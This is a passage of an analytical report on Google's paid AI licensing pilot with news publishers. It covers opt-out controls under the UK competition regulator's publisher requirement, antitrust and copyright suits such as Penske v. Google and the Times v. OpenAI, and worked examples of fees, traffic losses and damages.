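Jon Slade of the Financial Times focused on the kind of market that AI companies and publishers were creating more than on lost traffic. He praised Google for "showing up to the debate" and said that deals like this one were an opportunity to stop rewarding clickbait and copies of other people's stories, and instead pay organisations that check their reporting and invest in investigations. He argued that fair payment also helps AI companies, because their products need reliable journalism to be accurate.

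The Financial Times has good reason to make this argument. It earns much of its money from subscribers and publishes a lot of reporting that competitors can't easily match, so a market that paid for original work would suit it well. It is unclear whether Google's pilot is such a market, because it is not publicly known whether Google pays more for an investigation than for a rewritten press release. Slade called the negotiations "a long road" and said Google had recognised "the things that matter to us in a licensing arrangement", but did not say what those things were.

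Connal also said at the same conference that Google's Gemini app will give priority to links from publications the user already pays for, and that Google expects to bring the feature to AI Overviews and AI Mode. This could help subscription publishers such as the Financial Times keep their subscribers, but Tobitt does not describe it as part of the pilot.

Reach, by contrast, makes most of its titles free to read and depends heavily on visits from Google. Explaining the deal, its chief executive, Piers North, said that Reach's real-time reporting, "on-the-ground local insight" and archives are distinctive and remain valuable as AI companies look for ways to set their products apart, according to Abu-Fadel. He added that Reach was "pleased to work with those companies who recognise this value".

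The argument about local insight is the strongest of these. Dozens of outlets report a prime minister's resignation, and an AI company can get the facts from any of them. But if only one reporter attends a planning meeting in Hull, the company has no other source for what happened there. However, Reach has been cutting its editorial staff, and with fewer reporters it will have less of this material to sell when the contract comes up for renewal.

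The same reasoning applies to local partners in the United States, such as Shaw Media and Oil City News. Reuters quotes none of them on why they joined, and Reach's reference to local insight comes closest to a local publisher's explanation. A small paper may also sign because few other AI companies are likely to make it an offer. Even a modest fee could matter when, as Phillips pointed out, two or three American papers close every week.

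Reuters does not quote Axios either. But Abu-Fadel reports that Axios publisher Nicholas Johnston has argued that publishers should understand where their journalism appears in AI answers before they negotiate with AI companies. This is sensible because a publisher whose work appears often has more to sell. His advice suggests that Axios may have studied its own presence in AI answers before signing, although he was speaking generally, not explaining the deal with Google.

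Nearly all of these statements come from executives announcing or defending a deal, who have good reason to talk about innovation rather than falling income. Glenn Gabe, the search consultant who spotted the first article overviews, gave a blunter reason to sign. When people worried that the summaries would reduce clicks, he replied, "But at least they are being paid", according to PPC Land.

### How many lost visits a fee would cover

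Computing describes the payments in the pilot as a way to offset a possible fall in traffic. Since the fees are secret, nobody outside can check whether they do, but the calculation itself is simple:

lost visits covered = fee ÷ revenue per visit

Suppose a newspaper earns $20 in advertising for every thousand visits, and Google offers it $500,000 a year. The fee would replace the advertising revenue from 25 million lost visits a year. If the newspaper earned $10 per thousand visits, the same fee would cover the loss of 50 million.

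For a large site, 25 million visits is not many. The Similarweb figures imply that Forbes had about 184 million visits in October 2024 and about 108 million fewer a year later. A $500,000 fee would cover roughly one week of the advertising revenue lost from that drop. If a county newspaper with 2 million visits a month lost its entire audience for a year, the same fee would more than cover its lost advertising revenue.

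The calculation leaves out subscriptions, which can matter more than advertising. If one visit in 2,000 leads to a subscription worth $100, a thousand visits bring in another $50 on average. That raises the value of a thousand visits from $20 to $70, so the $500,000 fee covers only about 7 million lost visits. A publisher that sells subscriptions should ask for a higher fee than a free site with the same traffic.

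Most of the visits a newspaper loses may be lost whether or not it joins the pilot, because AI Overviews can draw on its articles either way. In the next example, the newspaper expects to lose 30 million visits this year even without signing. It would lose another 2 million if it signed, because some people would read Google's summaries instead of its articles.

| | Refuses | Signs |
|---|---|---|
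| Visits lost regardless of the deal | 30 million | 30 million |
| Further visits lost because of the deal | None | 2 million |
| Lost advertising at $20 per thousand visits | $600,000 | $640,000 |
| Fee from Google | None | $500,000 |
| Change in income for the year | −$600,000 | −$140,000 |

The newspaper is worse off than last year either way, but it loses $460,000 less by signing. It should therefore sign as long as it expects the deal itself to cause the loss of fewer than 25 million additional visits. It would have even more reason to sign if refusing also cost it the older annual fee that Google reportedly plans to end.

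For now, the extra losses are probably small, because article overviews appear only on publications' own pages in Google News. They could grow if the contracts let Google use the same articles in more popular products. When the contract ends, the fee stops, but readers used to AI summaries may not return to the publication's site, so a deal that makes money in its first year could lose money over five years.

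Publishers that still get a lot of readers from Google have the most to lose from such a change. In Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul*, Joshua Jaffe, head of growth and audience at the American Jewish publisher 70 Faces Media, said that search can still bring "meaningful traffic" to a site that has kept its ranking, but that a site that has already lost its audience will find it very hard to recover. The other publishers interviewed recommended building mailing lists and direct relationships with readers, which would make a publisher less dependent on Google's traffic and fees. This takes time, and a licence fee could help pay for the work.

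A few companies have decided that the traffic they still get from Google isn't worth letting it use their content. In August 2025, the personal finance site WalletHub blocked 40,000 of its pages from Google's index, according to Fortune (2025). Its chief executive, Odysseas Papadimitriou, accused Google of stealing content and compared dealing with the company to being a restaurant owner visited by the Mafia. WalletHub gave up any visits those pages still got from Google Search and received no fee in return.

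## Whether publishers can refuse: opt-out controls and competition law

What Google will pay for a licence depends on what it can do without one. Suppose that a newspaper's articles would add $1 million a year to the value of Google's AI features, and that Google could get $900,000 of that value without a contract, by crawling the newspaper's open web pages. The most it should pay is the difference:

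highest price = value with the licence − value without it

In this case that is $100,000. If the newspaper could stop the unlicensed use, the ceiling would rise towards $1 million but not reach it, because Google could still answer many of the same questions from other newspapers.

Google staff connected opt-outs with money in April 2024, a month before AI Overviews (earlier called "SGE") launched in the United States. Their internal slides, *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024), later became an exhibit in the American search monopoly case. The staff compared six options, from adding no controls to letting publishers refuse grounding. They recommended keeping the existing controls and "silently" updating the public description of one of them. They also advised against telling publishers that this control would opt them out of grounding, "as this is evolving into a space for monetization".

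That phrase is ambiguous, but it most naturally means that publishers could charge for grounding if they knew they could withhold it. The slide also has a note that there might be some flexibility on this point, so the decision was not final. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI*, the options had labels ranging from "hard red line" to "likely unstable", and Google seems to have picked one labeled "likely unstable".

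### What each control stops

Googlebot, Google's main crawler, collects pages for ordinary search results, AI answers and model development in a single visit, so a publisher can't block it for only some of these purposes. Publishers have to rely on instructions that Google promises to follow once it has the page. The consultation version of *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes the three main instructions available in January 2026. Google began testing a fourth in June.

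| Control | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot, or a "noindex" tag | Normal listings in Search and use in its AI features | Google's use of copies in open datasets |
| "Nosnippet" tag | Text previews, and use in AI Overviews and AI Mode | The bare link in ordinary results; training of Gemini models |
| Google-Extended | Training of future Gemini models; grounding in the Gemini app | Use in AI Overviews and AI Mode |
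| Search Console control | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features | Ordinary results; grounding in the Gemini app |

Few news sites can realistically block the crawler. Google Search and Discover supplied 37 percent of online referrals to a group of news publishers that the CMA examined, more than all other outside sources combined.

The nosnippet tag keeps the link but removes the text that helps people decide whether to click. The CMA cites Google research in which a roughly similar display cut traffic to publishers by 45 percent. The research dates from 2019, before Search had any generative features, and Google had a reason to emphasise a large loss because it published the research while arguing against the EU's copyright directive. Even if the true figure were half as big, a publisher would be taking a serious risk by using the tag.

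Google-Extended is an instruction in robots.txt, the file in which a site tells crawlers what they may do. Using it does not lower a site's search ranking, according to Google, but it does not apply to AI Overviews. The CMA also found that publishers were unsure which products outside Search Google-Extended covered. Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance called Google's tools "deliberately weak" in Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines*. The 2024 slides give her criticism some support, since Google's staff had considered stronger tools and recommended against them.

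The Search Console control nearly combines the two strongest options on those slides. Sites are included in Search's generative features by default, but their owners can exclude them, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. When Google announced the control in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, it promised not to use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. Google may still use an excluded site's pages for other purposes in Search, such as helping its systems understand the language of queries, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI*.

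### What refusing would cost one newspaper

A hypothetical newspaper wants to keep its reporting out of AI Overviews. It gets 1 million visits a month from Google Search, including 40,000 through links in AI answers, and earns $20 in advertising per thousand visits.

If the newspaper blocks Googlebot, it loses all of those visits, worth $240,000 a year. If it uses nosnippet, it loses the 40,000 visits from AI answers and, using Google's figure of 45 percent, another 432,000 from ordinary results, together worth about $113,000 a year. With the Search Console control, it loses only the 40,000, worth $9,600 a year. Google-Extended would not help with AI Overviews, but the newspaper could add it to keep its articles out of the Gemini app as well.

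On these numbers, refusing would cost the newspaper $9,600 with the new control, compared with $113,000 with nosnippet, a drop of more than 90 percent. This makes its threat to leave more believable, so it should be able to ask for more.

Two complications could remove much of that advantage. AI Overviews sometimes contain a Top Stories box, an older feature that sends news sites a lot of readers. A search specialist quoted in Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* thinks opting out will probably remove a publisher from those boxes too, though Google hasn't confirmed it. If the newspaper lost another 100,000 visits a month as a result, the yearly cost would rise to $33,600.

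The pilot could also make opting out more expensive. Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot if they leave AI Overviews. If it did so, and had been offering this newspaper $100,000 a year, opting out would cost the newspaper $109,600 in all, nearly as much as using nosnippet. Google would then be paying partly for the newspaper's content and partly for its agreement not to use the opt-out control.

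### The British requirement

The CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search on 10 October 2025. A 2024 law lets the regulator set rules for the conduct of a company with this status without first proving that the company broke any. The CMA proposed a rule on publishers' content on 28 January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June, the first such rule under the new system. It covers anyone who puts content on the web, not only news organisations.

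The final version of the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers keep content collected by its search crawler out of generative AI, both inside and outside Search. The requirement covers grounding, training and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular task. The proposal had left out fine-tuning within Search, and many publishers objected that Google could use this fine-tuning to get around an opt-out from grounding.

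Google doesn't have to remove articles already in its models. It may also keep using open-source datasets, even if they contain pages whose owners have opted out. But it must not get around an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site. If a site opts out in Britain, Google must not rank it lower in ordinary search results or retaliate against it in another country.

Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately in AI answers and give readers a clear way to reach them. The CMA originally linked this duty to content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that this was inherently difficult to determine and might force it to show dozens of irrelevant sources. The CMA removed the term, accepting that it was ambiguous and technically hard to apply.

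This objection is in tension with the AI contribution pilot, which bases payments on the same kind of judgement. Google may have a measure that is good enough for a voluntary test but not for a legal duty. But if the measure is as unreliable as the objection suggests, participants have good reason to ask how Google calculates their payments.

#### The data publishers should receive

A newspaper can do the calculation above only if it knows how many visits it gets from AI answers. Google must therefore report how often a site's pages appear in AI features, how many clicks they receive and the share of appearances that lead to a click. It must also label visits that come from AI features, so that publishers can check for themselves whether those readers stay or subscribe.

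Many publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google replied that people move between the two and that separate figures would be volatile, and the CMA settled for combined totals. Publishers will therefore not be able to tell whether one sends them many more readers than the other.

The CMA's January document also shows that Google has run a randomised trial of how AI Overviews affect clicks to publishers' sites. Clicks fell on searches where an AI Overview appeared, but the CMA redacted the size of the fall in the published version. Google therefore knows more than publishers do about their losses when it negotiates with them.

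#### Payment is left for later

The requirement doesn't oblige Google to pay anyone. Some respondents, including DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms. They argued that AI Overviews are too prominent for publishers to leave in practice. The CMA answered that better controls would strengthen publishers' bargaining position, and that it would bring forward further measures "if needed" to ensure a fair exchange of value. It set no date for deciding whether further measures are needed.

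The CMA plans to judge whether the rule is working partly by looking at the deals publishers make with Google. But if Google does require its partners to stay in AI Overviews, a growing number of deals could mean that it is paying publishers not to use their new power to opt out. The CMA would have to examine the contracts to find out.

It isn't clear whether such a condition would break the rule. One of the rule's legal purposes is to prevent Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its generative AI alongside ordinary search, and a fee that depends on staying in AI Overviews looks like an incentive. But the specific ban on undermining the controls concerns how Google ranks and displays sites in search results. Google could argue it is free to choose its commercial partners.

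### Google's objections and what it has delivered

On the day of the CMA's proposal, Google said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring an opt-out specific to AI. Two weeks later, Sulina Connal told publishers that AI was integral to how Search works and that the new controls were a "huge engineering project", as Tobitt reported. Google began testing the Search Console control less than four months later.

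The speed doesn't prove that Connal was exaggerating, because one switch for a whole site is simpler than the page-level controls the CMA also wanted. Google told the CMA that page-level controls would require it to crawl sites constantly, at a cost to itself and to publishers, and would fragment users' experience. The CMA had seen no evidence that the controls would need more crawling, and noted that Google already offers similar page-by-page choices for other purposes. Google later confirmed that it could build the page-level controls in nine months.

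Google argued that withholding content from fine-tuning could make its ranking systems worse at judging that content, which would hurt the publishers that opted out. The CMA thought Google could manage this risk. Google also opposed separate controls for training and grounding outside Search, arguing that publishers could "free-ride" by accepting grounding for the traffic while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA did not require separate controls, but its reason was that it saw no evidence that its concerns called for them.

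The biggest dispute was over whether Google should use separate crawlers for search and AI instead of a switch in Search Console. The BBC, the Guardian's owner and others thought separate crawlers would be more effective, since a publisher could block the AI crawler before it copied anything. Google called this an extreme remedy. The CMA concluded that both approaches would work about equally well but that separate crawlers would cost more. It also pointed out that someone would still have to check what Google did with the pages inside its own systems. But a publisher can see in its own server records which crawlers visit, whereas it has to trust Google and the CMA that the switch works.

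Google had until 3 December 2026 to meet most of the requirement and another three months for the page-level control, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The CMA does not appear to have announced yet whether Google met the December deadline. The site-wide control has been available for months. Google did not mention clicks when it described the performance reports it launched in June.

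The British duty covers only answers shown to users in the UK, although a publisher based anywhere can benefit from it. Google chose to go further by offering the control globally, after a planned test with a small group of British sites, according to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*. The global release finished on 31 August, according to Something Inc.'s *Google's generative AI search control*, a marketing company's guide. Herdl's *Search Generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK* also describes the expansion. The Texas Tribune can therefore probably use the same control as the Mirror, but the CMA can't stop Google from changing or withdrawing it for American readers.

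### The European and American cases

The European Commission opened a formal competition investigation into Google on 9 December 2025, the day before the company launched its News AI pilot. It is examining whether Google is abusing a dominant position in search, either by imposing unfair terms on publishers or by giving itself access to content that rival AI developers can't match. The Commission was concerned that publishers could not keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a report by the Chinese trade site CBINEWS. The Commission is also examining Google's use of creators' YouTube videos to train AI.

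Unlike the CMA, the Commission has to prove an abuse before it can impose a fine or order a remedy against Google's wishes. The new control could help Google's defence by giving publishers a way to refuse. But it doesn't apply to content Google used before June 2026 or settle whether publishers should have been paid. The case was still open when the CMA issued its final decision in June.

In the United States, a court had already rejected a compulsory opt-out. After Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the Justice Department and a group of states asked him to make Google let publishers opt out of AI uses. On 2 September 2025, Mehta declined to order the opt-out, but he required Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government cross-appealed the following month. Even if the government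 wins, the opt-out may not return, because it was a small part of what the government had asked for.

Two weeks after Mehta's ruling, Axios' *Publishers shift AI ire to Google* (2025) linked Google's small number of AI deals with publishers to the lack of any real legal threat. Over the next three months, the CMA designated Google, the Commission opened its case and Google launched the pilot. Regulatory pressure may have made Google more willing to pay, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Google was already approaching publishers about the pilot in July 2025.

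### When one site leaves and its rivals stay

Google can still show an AI answer when a publisher opts out. Search Engine Land explains that the user's experience stays much the same, and only the set of sites that can appear in the answer changes. If one newspaper withdraws its report of a train strike, for example, Google can use another newspaper's report.

This gives publishers a collective action problem, in which each does best by staying even though all of them might do better by leaving together. In a simple example, ten newspapers cover the same story and equally share the clicks from 100,000 searches about it. Pew measured click rates of 15 percent without an AI summary and 8 percent with one, plus 1 percent for the links inside the summary. The example assumes that the summary causes the whole difference, and that Google can write it as long as at least one newspaper stays. The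 table shows how many clicks one newspaper gets.

| | The other nine stay | The other nine leave |
|---|---|---|
| It stays | 900 | 1,800 |
| It leaves | 800 | 1,500 |

If all ten newspapers stay in the summary, each gets 800 clicks from ordinary results and 100 from the summary. If all ten leave, the summary disappears and each gets 1,500. But a newspaper gets more clicks by staying, whatever the others do. If it is the only one that stays, it gets all 1,000 clicks from the summary on top of its 800. All ten therefore stay, even though each would get more clicks if they all left.

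The real situation is probably worse for newspapers, because Google could also write the summary using a broadcaster, Wikipedia or the train company's website. Even if every newspaper in the country opted out, Google might still show an AI answer.

A binding agreement to opt out together would solve the problem in the table, but competition law often forbids competitors from organising a boycott. The CMA gave all publishers the same options partly so that those who opt out would not lose traffic to rivals who had no way to do so. Although every publisher can therefore opt out, none has a reason to do it first.

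Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for websites, suggested to Digiday that publishers could pressure Google indirectly by broadly blocking the other AI companies. He argued that this would expose how much power Google has and might push it into concessions, but he did not expect this to happen soon. Publishers would also lose income from the companies they blocked, some of which already pay for news.

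A publisher with exclusive reporting has a better chance alone, but that advantage may last only a few hours because other outlets can report the facts in their own words. Google can then use their versions if those outlets have not opted out.

There appears to be no public count of the sites that have opted out, and no public data comparing a news publisher's traffic before and after opting out. Much of the published advice is to stay in. Something Inc. tells readers that "almost nobody" should use the control, and Herdl recommends staying in unless a business has a specific reason to leave. Both companies work in online marketing, where clients usually want to be more visible, so their advice may not suit a newspaper whose product is the information itself.

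Speakers at a Press Gazette event on 30 June took the opposite view, and publishers were told it would be a "travesty" if none of them tried the control, according to Tobitt. ProRata, an AI company whose co-founder was on the panel, sponsored the discussion.

Better evidence may come from the reports that Google must give the CMA every six months during the first year. They have to include data on how many publishers use each control, and the CMA expects Google to publish at least a summary. From March 2027, the page-level control should also let a publisher run its own test. A newspaper could withdraw a random half of its recipes from AI features and compare the visits each half gets over the next three months. The test would show what the newspaper gains or loses by opting out while its competitors stay in, but not what would happen if they opted out too.

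## Signing a deal compared with suing

A publisher that isn't satisfied with the price Google offers can sue. Penske Media sued Google in September 2025, three months before the News AI pilot began, and lost a year later. Most publishers that have sued over AI have sued other companies under copyright law, and the most important of those cases is still undecided.

### Penske Media's case against Google

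Penske owns Rolling Stone, Variety, Billboard, The Hollywood Reporter and other entertainment titles. On 12 September 2025, it sued Google in federal court in Washington, alleging that Google uses its dominance in search to make publishers supply articles for AI Overviews. At the time, Google had not yet introduced the Search Console control that lets sites opt out of AI Overviews.

According to Penske's complaint, AI Overviews appeared on about 20 percent of the Google searches that link to its sites. The company's affiliate revenue, its commission when readers buy products through its links, had fallen by more than a third from its peak. Penske also alleged that Google trained the AI in Search on articles whose owners had opted out of training.

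Penske sued under competition law rather than copyright law because its main grievance was coercion, which copyright law doesn't address. Against a copyright claim, Google could also have argued that its summaries only repeat facts, or that Penske had allowed Google to crawl its sites. Competition law let Penske build on Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 ruling against Google's search monopoly, and it allows a winning plaintiff to recover three times its losses. But Penske had to show that Google's conduct was of a type that American courts recognise as anticompetitive.

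Penske's legal theory was reciprocal dealing, in which a company sells to a customer only if the customer supplies something in return. A steelmaker, for example, might ship its freight only with railways that buy its steel. John Mark Newman, a competition law scholar at the University of Memphis, told the Columbia Journalism Review that this was "an old-school theory that was developed for physical conglomerate markets". American enforcers used it against large conglomerates in the 1960s. Newman thought it might succeed where other approaches had failed.

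In January 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It described its conduct as a lawful "refusal to deal" on the terms Penske preferred, according to Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*. American law generally lets even a monopolist choose its trading partners and terms. In March, Google added that Penske was relying on an "unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'", according to MLex's *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims* (2026).

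Mehta also heard Penske's case and dismissed it on 30 September 2026, along with a similar suit by the education company Chegg. He wrote that Penske and Chegg had described only an "expectation" that Google would send them visitors if they made their content available free, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). His ruling means that the unwritten trade of articles for visitors does not count as an agreement under competition law.

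久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, reports that Mehta also rejected the companies' tying claims because they had not shown that Google was dealing in separate products, and their attempted monopolisation claims because they had defined the market too vaguely. He did not examine the state-law claims, so the companies may be able to bring them in a state court.

Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers whose work Google reuses without paying, but that competition law could not substitute for legislation. He did not decide whether Google had infringed anyone's copyright (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). Penske and Chegg can appeal, but neither appears to have said it will.

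Publishers in the pilot have a written agreement with Google. If it requires them to stay in AI Overviews, as the New York Post reported, they could point to an explicit condition of the kind Penske lacked, but they may also have promised not to sue.

An appeals court could overturn Mehta's 2024 monopoly finding. The Justice Department and Google asked the court to hear arguments in that case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Without the finding, the next publisher to bring a case like Penske's would have to prove for itself that Google has a monopoly.

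### Other suits against Google

Two small newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle in Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers, had already lost a related case. They had accused Google of tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. Mehta dismissed the case on 20 March 2026, PPC Land reports.

Mehta answered that Google was, at most, supplying one product on condition that publishers supplied another, which courts do not consider tying. He also held that Google Search and AI Overviews are not separate products, according to Press Gazette. The conditional supply he described sounds much like reciprocal dealing, the theory he rejected six months later because there was no agreement. Together, the two rulings leave publishers few ways to challenge AI Overviews under current American competition law. The Helena paper's co-owner said the group might appeal (Courier-Herald's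 *Publishers lose Google case, for now*).

Book and journal publishers have instead sued Google under copyright law. Hachette Book Group, Cengage Learning, Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow filed suit in New York in July 2026, MediaPost's *Hachette, Elsevier Sue Google, Claiming It Used Their Content To Build Gemini* (2026) reports. They allege that Google built Gemini from millions of books and articles without permission or payment and now competes with them by offering detailed summaries. If a court ruled on these summaries, news publishers could use its reasoning, though a summary of a textbook may replace a lot more protected writing than a summary of a news report.

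In a European case, an adviser to the EU's highest court said in November that Gemini may infringe publishers' copyright when its answers reproduce recognisable parts of their articles or get around paywalls, according to Slashdot's *EU Court Advisor Warns Google AI Chatbot May Breach Copyright Rules* (2026). The judges often follow such advice but don't have to. If they follow it here, European publishers would have a stronger claim against close copies than against short summaries in new words.

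### Claims about training and claims about answers

An AI company can infringe copyright when it copies articles to train a model, and again when its product shows text from those articles. These are separate claims, so a publisher can win one and lose the other.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Times and the other news publishers in the litigation now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The AI companies have asked the judge to decide without a trial that their training was lawful. The judge had not ruled by 2 November and does not appear to have ruled since.

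The American government supports the AI companies, and told the judge that using copyrighted texts for training should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organisations replied that the companies want to be able to freely copy entire articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

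The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief that supports neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation considers training the models behind ChatGPT probably lawful, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably unlawful. If the judge agreed, AI companies could keep training without licences but might need them for grounding. Google would then have a legal reason to pay for the kind of use in the pilot, and less reason to pay for training.

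American law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proving any loss. The upper limit rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the minimum, damages for 10.8 million works would come to $8.1 billion.

The figure could be much lower even if the publishers won. The law allows only one award for a compilation, and in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York treated a music album as one work. If the judge counted every 100 articles as one newspaper issue, for example, the minimum would fall to $81 million.

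#### Brave and Perplexity

Several newer suits focus on what AI products show users. The Times and three other newspapers have sued Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine and sells AI developers access to its search results. Rijo (2026) reports in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* that Brave's service returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one article when the Times tested it. The newspapers also want the money Brave made by replacing advertisements, a claim that doesn't depend on whether Brave copied anything unlawfully.

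News Corp's own dispute with Brave ended on 4 December 2026. *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that the companies permanently dropped all their claims and counterclaims and did not disclose the terms. The settlement gives other publishers no ruling to cite, and because outsiders can't tell whether Brave paid anything, it gives them no price to refer to either.

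Publishers had filed about six suits against Perplexity by June, including those from the Times, the Chicago Tribune and CNN (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). Perplexity's defence that no one can copyright facts would be much stronger for a two-sentence summary than for 1,291 matching words. A publisher that objects to short summaries, as Penske did, therefore has a harder copyright case than one that can show long copied passages, and more reason to consider Google's fee.

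### Fair use and lost licence fees

The AI companies' main defence in the American copyright cases is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose of the copying, especially whether it serves a new purpose or replaces the original.
2. The nature of the work. Factual writing such as news gets less protection than fiction.
3. How much of the work the defendant copied.
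4. The effect on the market for the work and on its value.

An AI company can harm a newspaper's market by giving answers that replace its articles, or by using articles for free that it would otherwise have paid to license. A looser theory, called market dilution, is that models harm the market by flooding it with competing text, even if none of it copies a particular article. Rijo notes that several of the briefs supporting OpenAI attack this theory.

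The argument about lost licence fees can be circular, because a publisher could claim a lost fee for any unpaid use, which would leave nothing for fair use to protect. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York limited the argument to markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files, and publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house. The court counted the lost fees as harm, reasoning that unpaid copying is less fair when an easy way to pay exists.

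This precedent binds the judge in the Times's case. Google's agreements with more than 400 publications are useful evidence under it because they make a market for AI uses of news look established.

#### The Ross ruling

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled on 29 September 2026 that Ross's AI training was not fair use. Ross had built a search engine for lawyers. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training documents using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The search engine showed users only passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy, so the dispute was about the training rather than the search results.

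Ross lost in the lower court partly because it failed to prove that there was no potential market for licensing training data, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). On appeal, Ross argued that no such market could exist because it was the only company that had used headnotes for AI, Sterne Kessler reports. An AI company today could hardly claim to be the only one that has used news articles.

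Commentators disagree about how far the appeal ruling reaches. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that it rules out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which seems too broad. In the introduction to the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross used the material for a very similar purpose and aimed to compete directly.

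Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges also stressed that the case was not about generative AI, and that copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test how broadly the ruling applies almost immediately. The ruling doesn't bind courts in New York, where the Times is suing.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California refused to count lost fees for training in suits by book authors, one against Anthropic and one against Meta. Both held that an author is not entitled to a market for licensing books as training material when the training is transformative. On that view, even thousands of training licences would not be evidence of market harm under the fourth factor. The publishers in the Times's case need the New York judge to follow *Texaco* instead.

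A licence is also better evidence for the uses it covers than for others. Google could argue that its pilot contracts pay publishers for summaries, delivery and archives, not for training on open web pages, which it considers lawful without a licence. The reported "no-sue" terms could weaken the evidence further, since Google may be paying partly to avoid a lawsuit.

### How a licence can set a low price

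A contract that helps a publisher prove there is a market for its work can also help the defendant argue that the work is worth little. In *Davis v. The Gap* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York held that a copyright owner may recover the market value of the licence an infringer should have bought. The clothing company had, without Davis's permission, run an advertisement showing a man wearing eyewear that Davis designed. Davis wanted $2.5 million in licence fees.

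Davis could show that a magazine had once paid $50 to publish a photograph of someone wearing the eyewear. The court said this was enough for a jury to find some market value, and that a jury could set a higher figure if Gap's advertisement had reached more people. The $50 licence let Davis's claim proceed, but it also gave the jury a very low starting point.

Google's small payments in the AI contribution pilot could affect a publisher in the same way. If a participating site sued and had to prove its loss, Google could cite those payments as the going rate. No court appears to have used them this way yet. The site could reply that the payments are not a market price, because Google alone sets them and can use the site's pages in AI Overviews whether or not the site accepts.

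A low licence price hurts a publisher's claim less if the publisher registered its work in time. Suppose an AI company unlawfully copied 10,000 separate articles from a newspaper, and the market price of a licence is $1 per article. If the newspaper registered the articles in time, it can claim at least $750 for each, or $7.5 million. If it didn't, it has to prove its actual loss, which might be $10,000, or show what profit the AI company made from the copying. A low price can still matter for registered articles, because courts consider lost revenue, among other things, when they choose a figure above the minimum.

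Plaintiffs will point to larger sums. News Corp's agreement with Meta is worth up to $50 million a year, according to Tobitt. Mills reports that a court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. It is a poor benchmark for news because Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies of the books, and the judge had already found that the training itself was fair use. A newspaper whose articles are free to read online may have no comparable claim.

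### What each route offers

| | Signing with Google | Suing an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| **Certainty** | The contract sets the payment terms | The result can range from nothing to a very large award |
| **Time** | Income can start soon after signing | The Times has waited almost three years for a ruling on fair use |
| **Cost** | Negotiation, and any visits lost to AI features | The Times spent $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024 |
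| **Control over use** | Whatever limits the contract contains | A court can order the copying to stop, or declare it lawful |
| **Precedent** | None, because the terms are secret | A public ruling, which may help or hurt other publishers |
| **Relations with Google** | A business partnership, probably easier to renew or extend | Hostile if Google is the defendant, otherwise largely unaffected |

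The size of a publisher's archive can decide which route pays better. In a hypothetical case, Google offers a newspaper $1 million over two years, while a lawsuit would cost $6 million. The newspaper owns 20,000 registered articles, and a court would award $750 for each, or $15 million in total. Suing is the better choice only if

chance of winning × $15 million − $6 million > $1 million,

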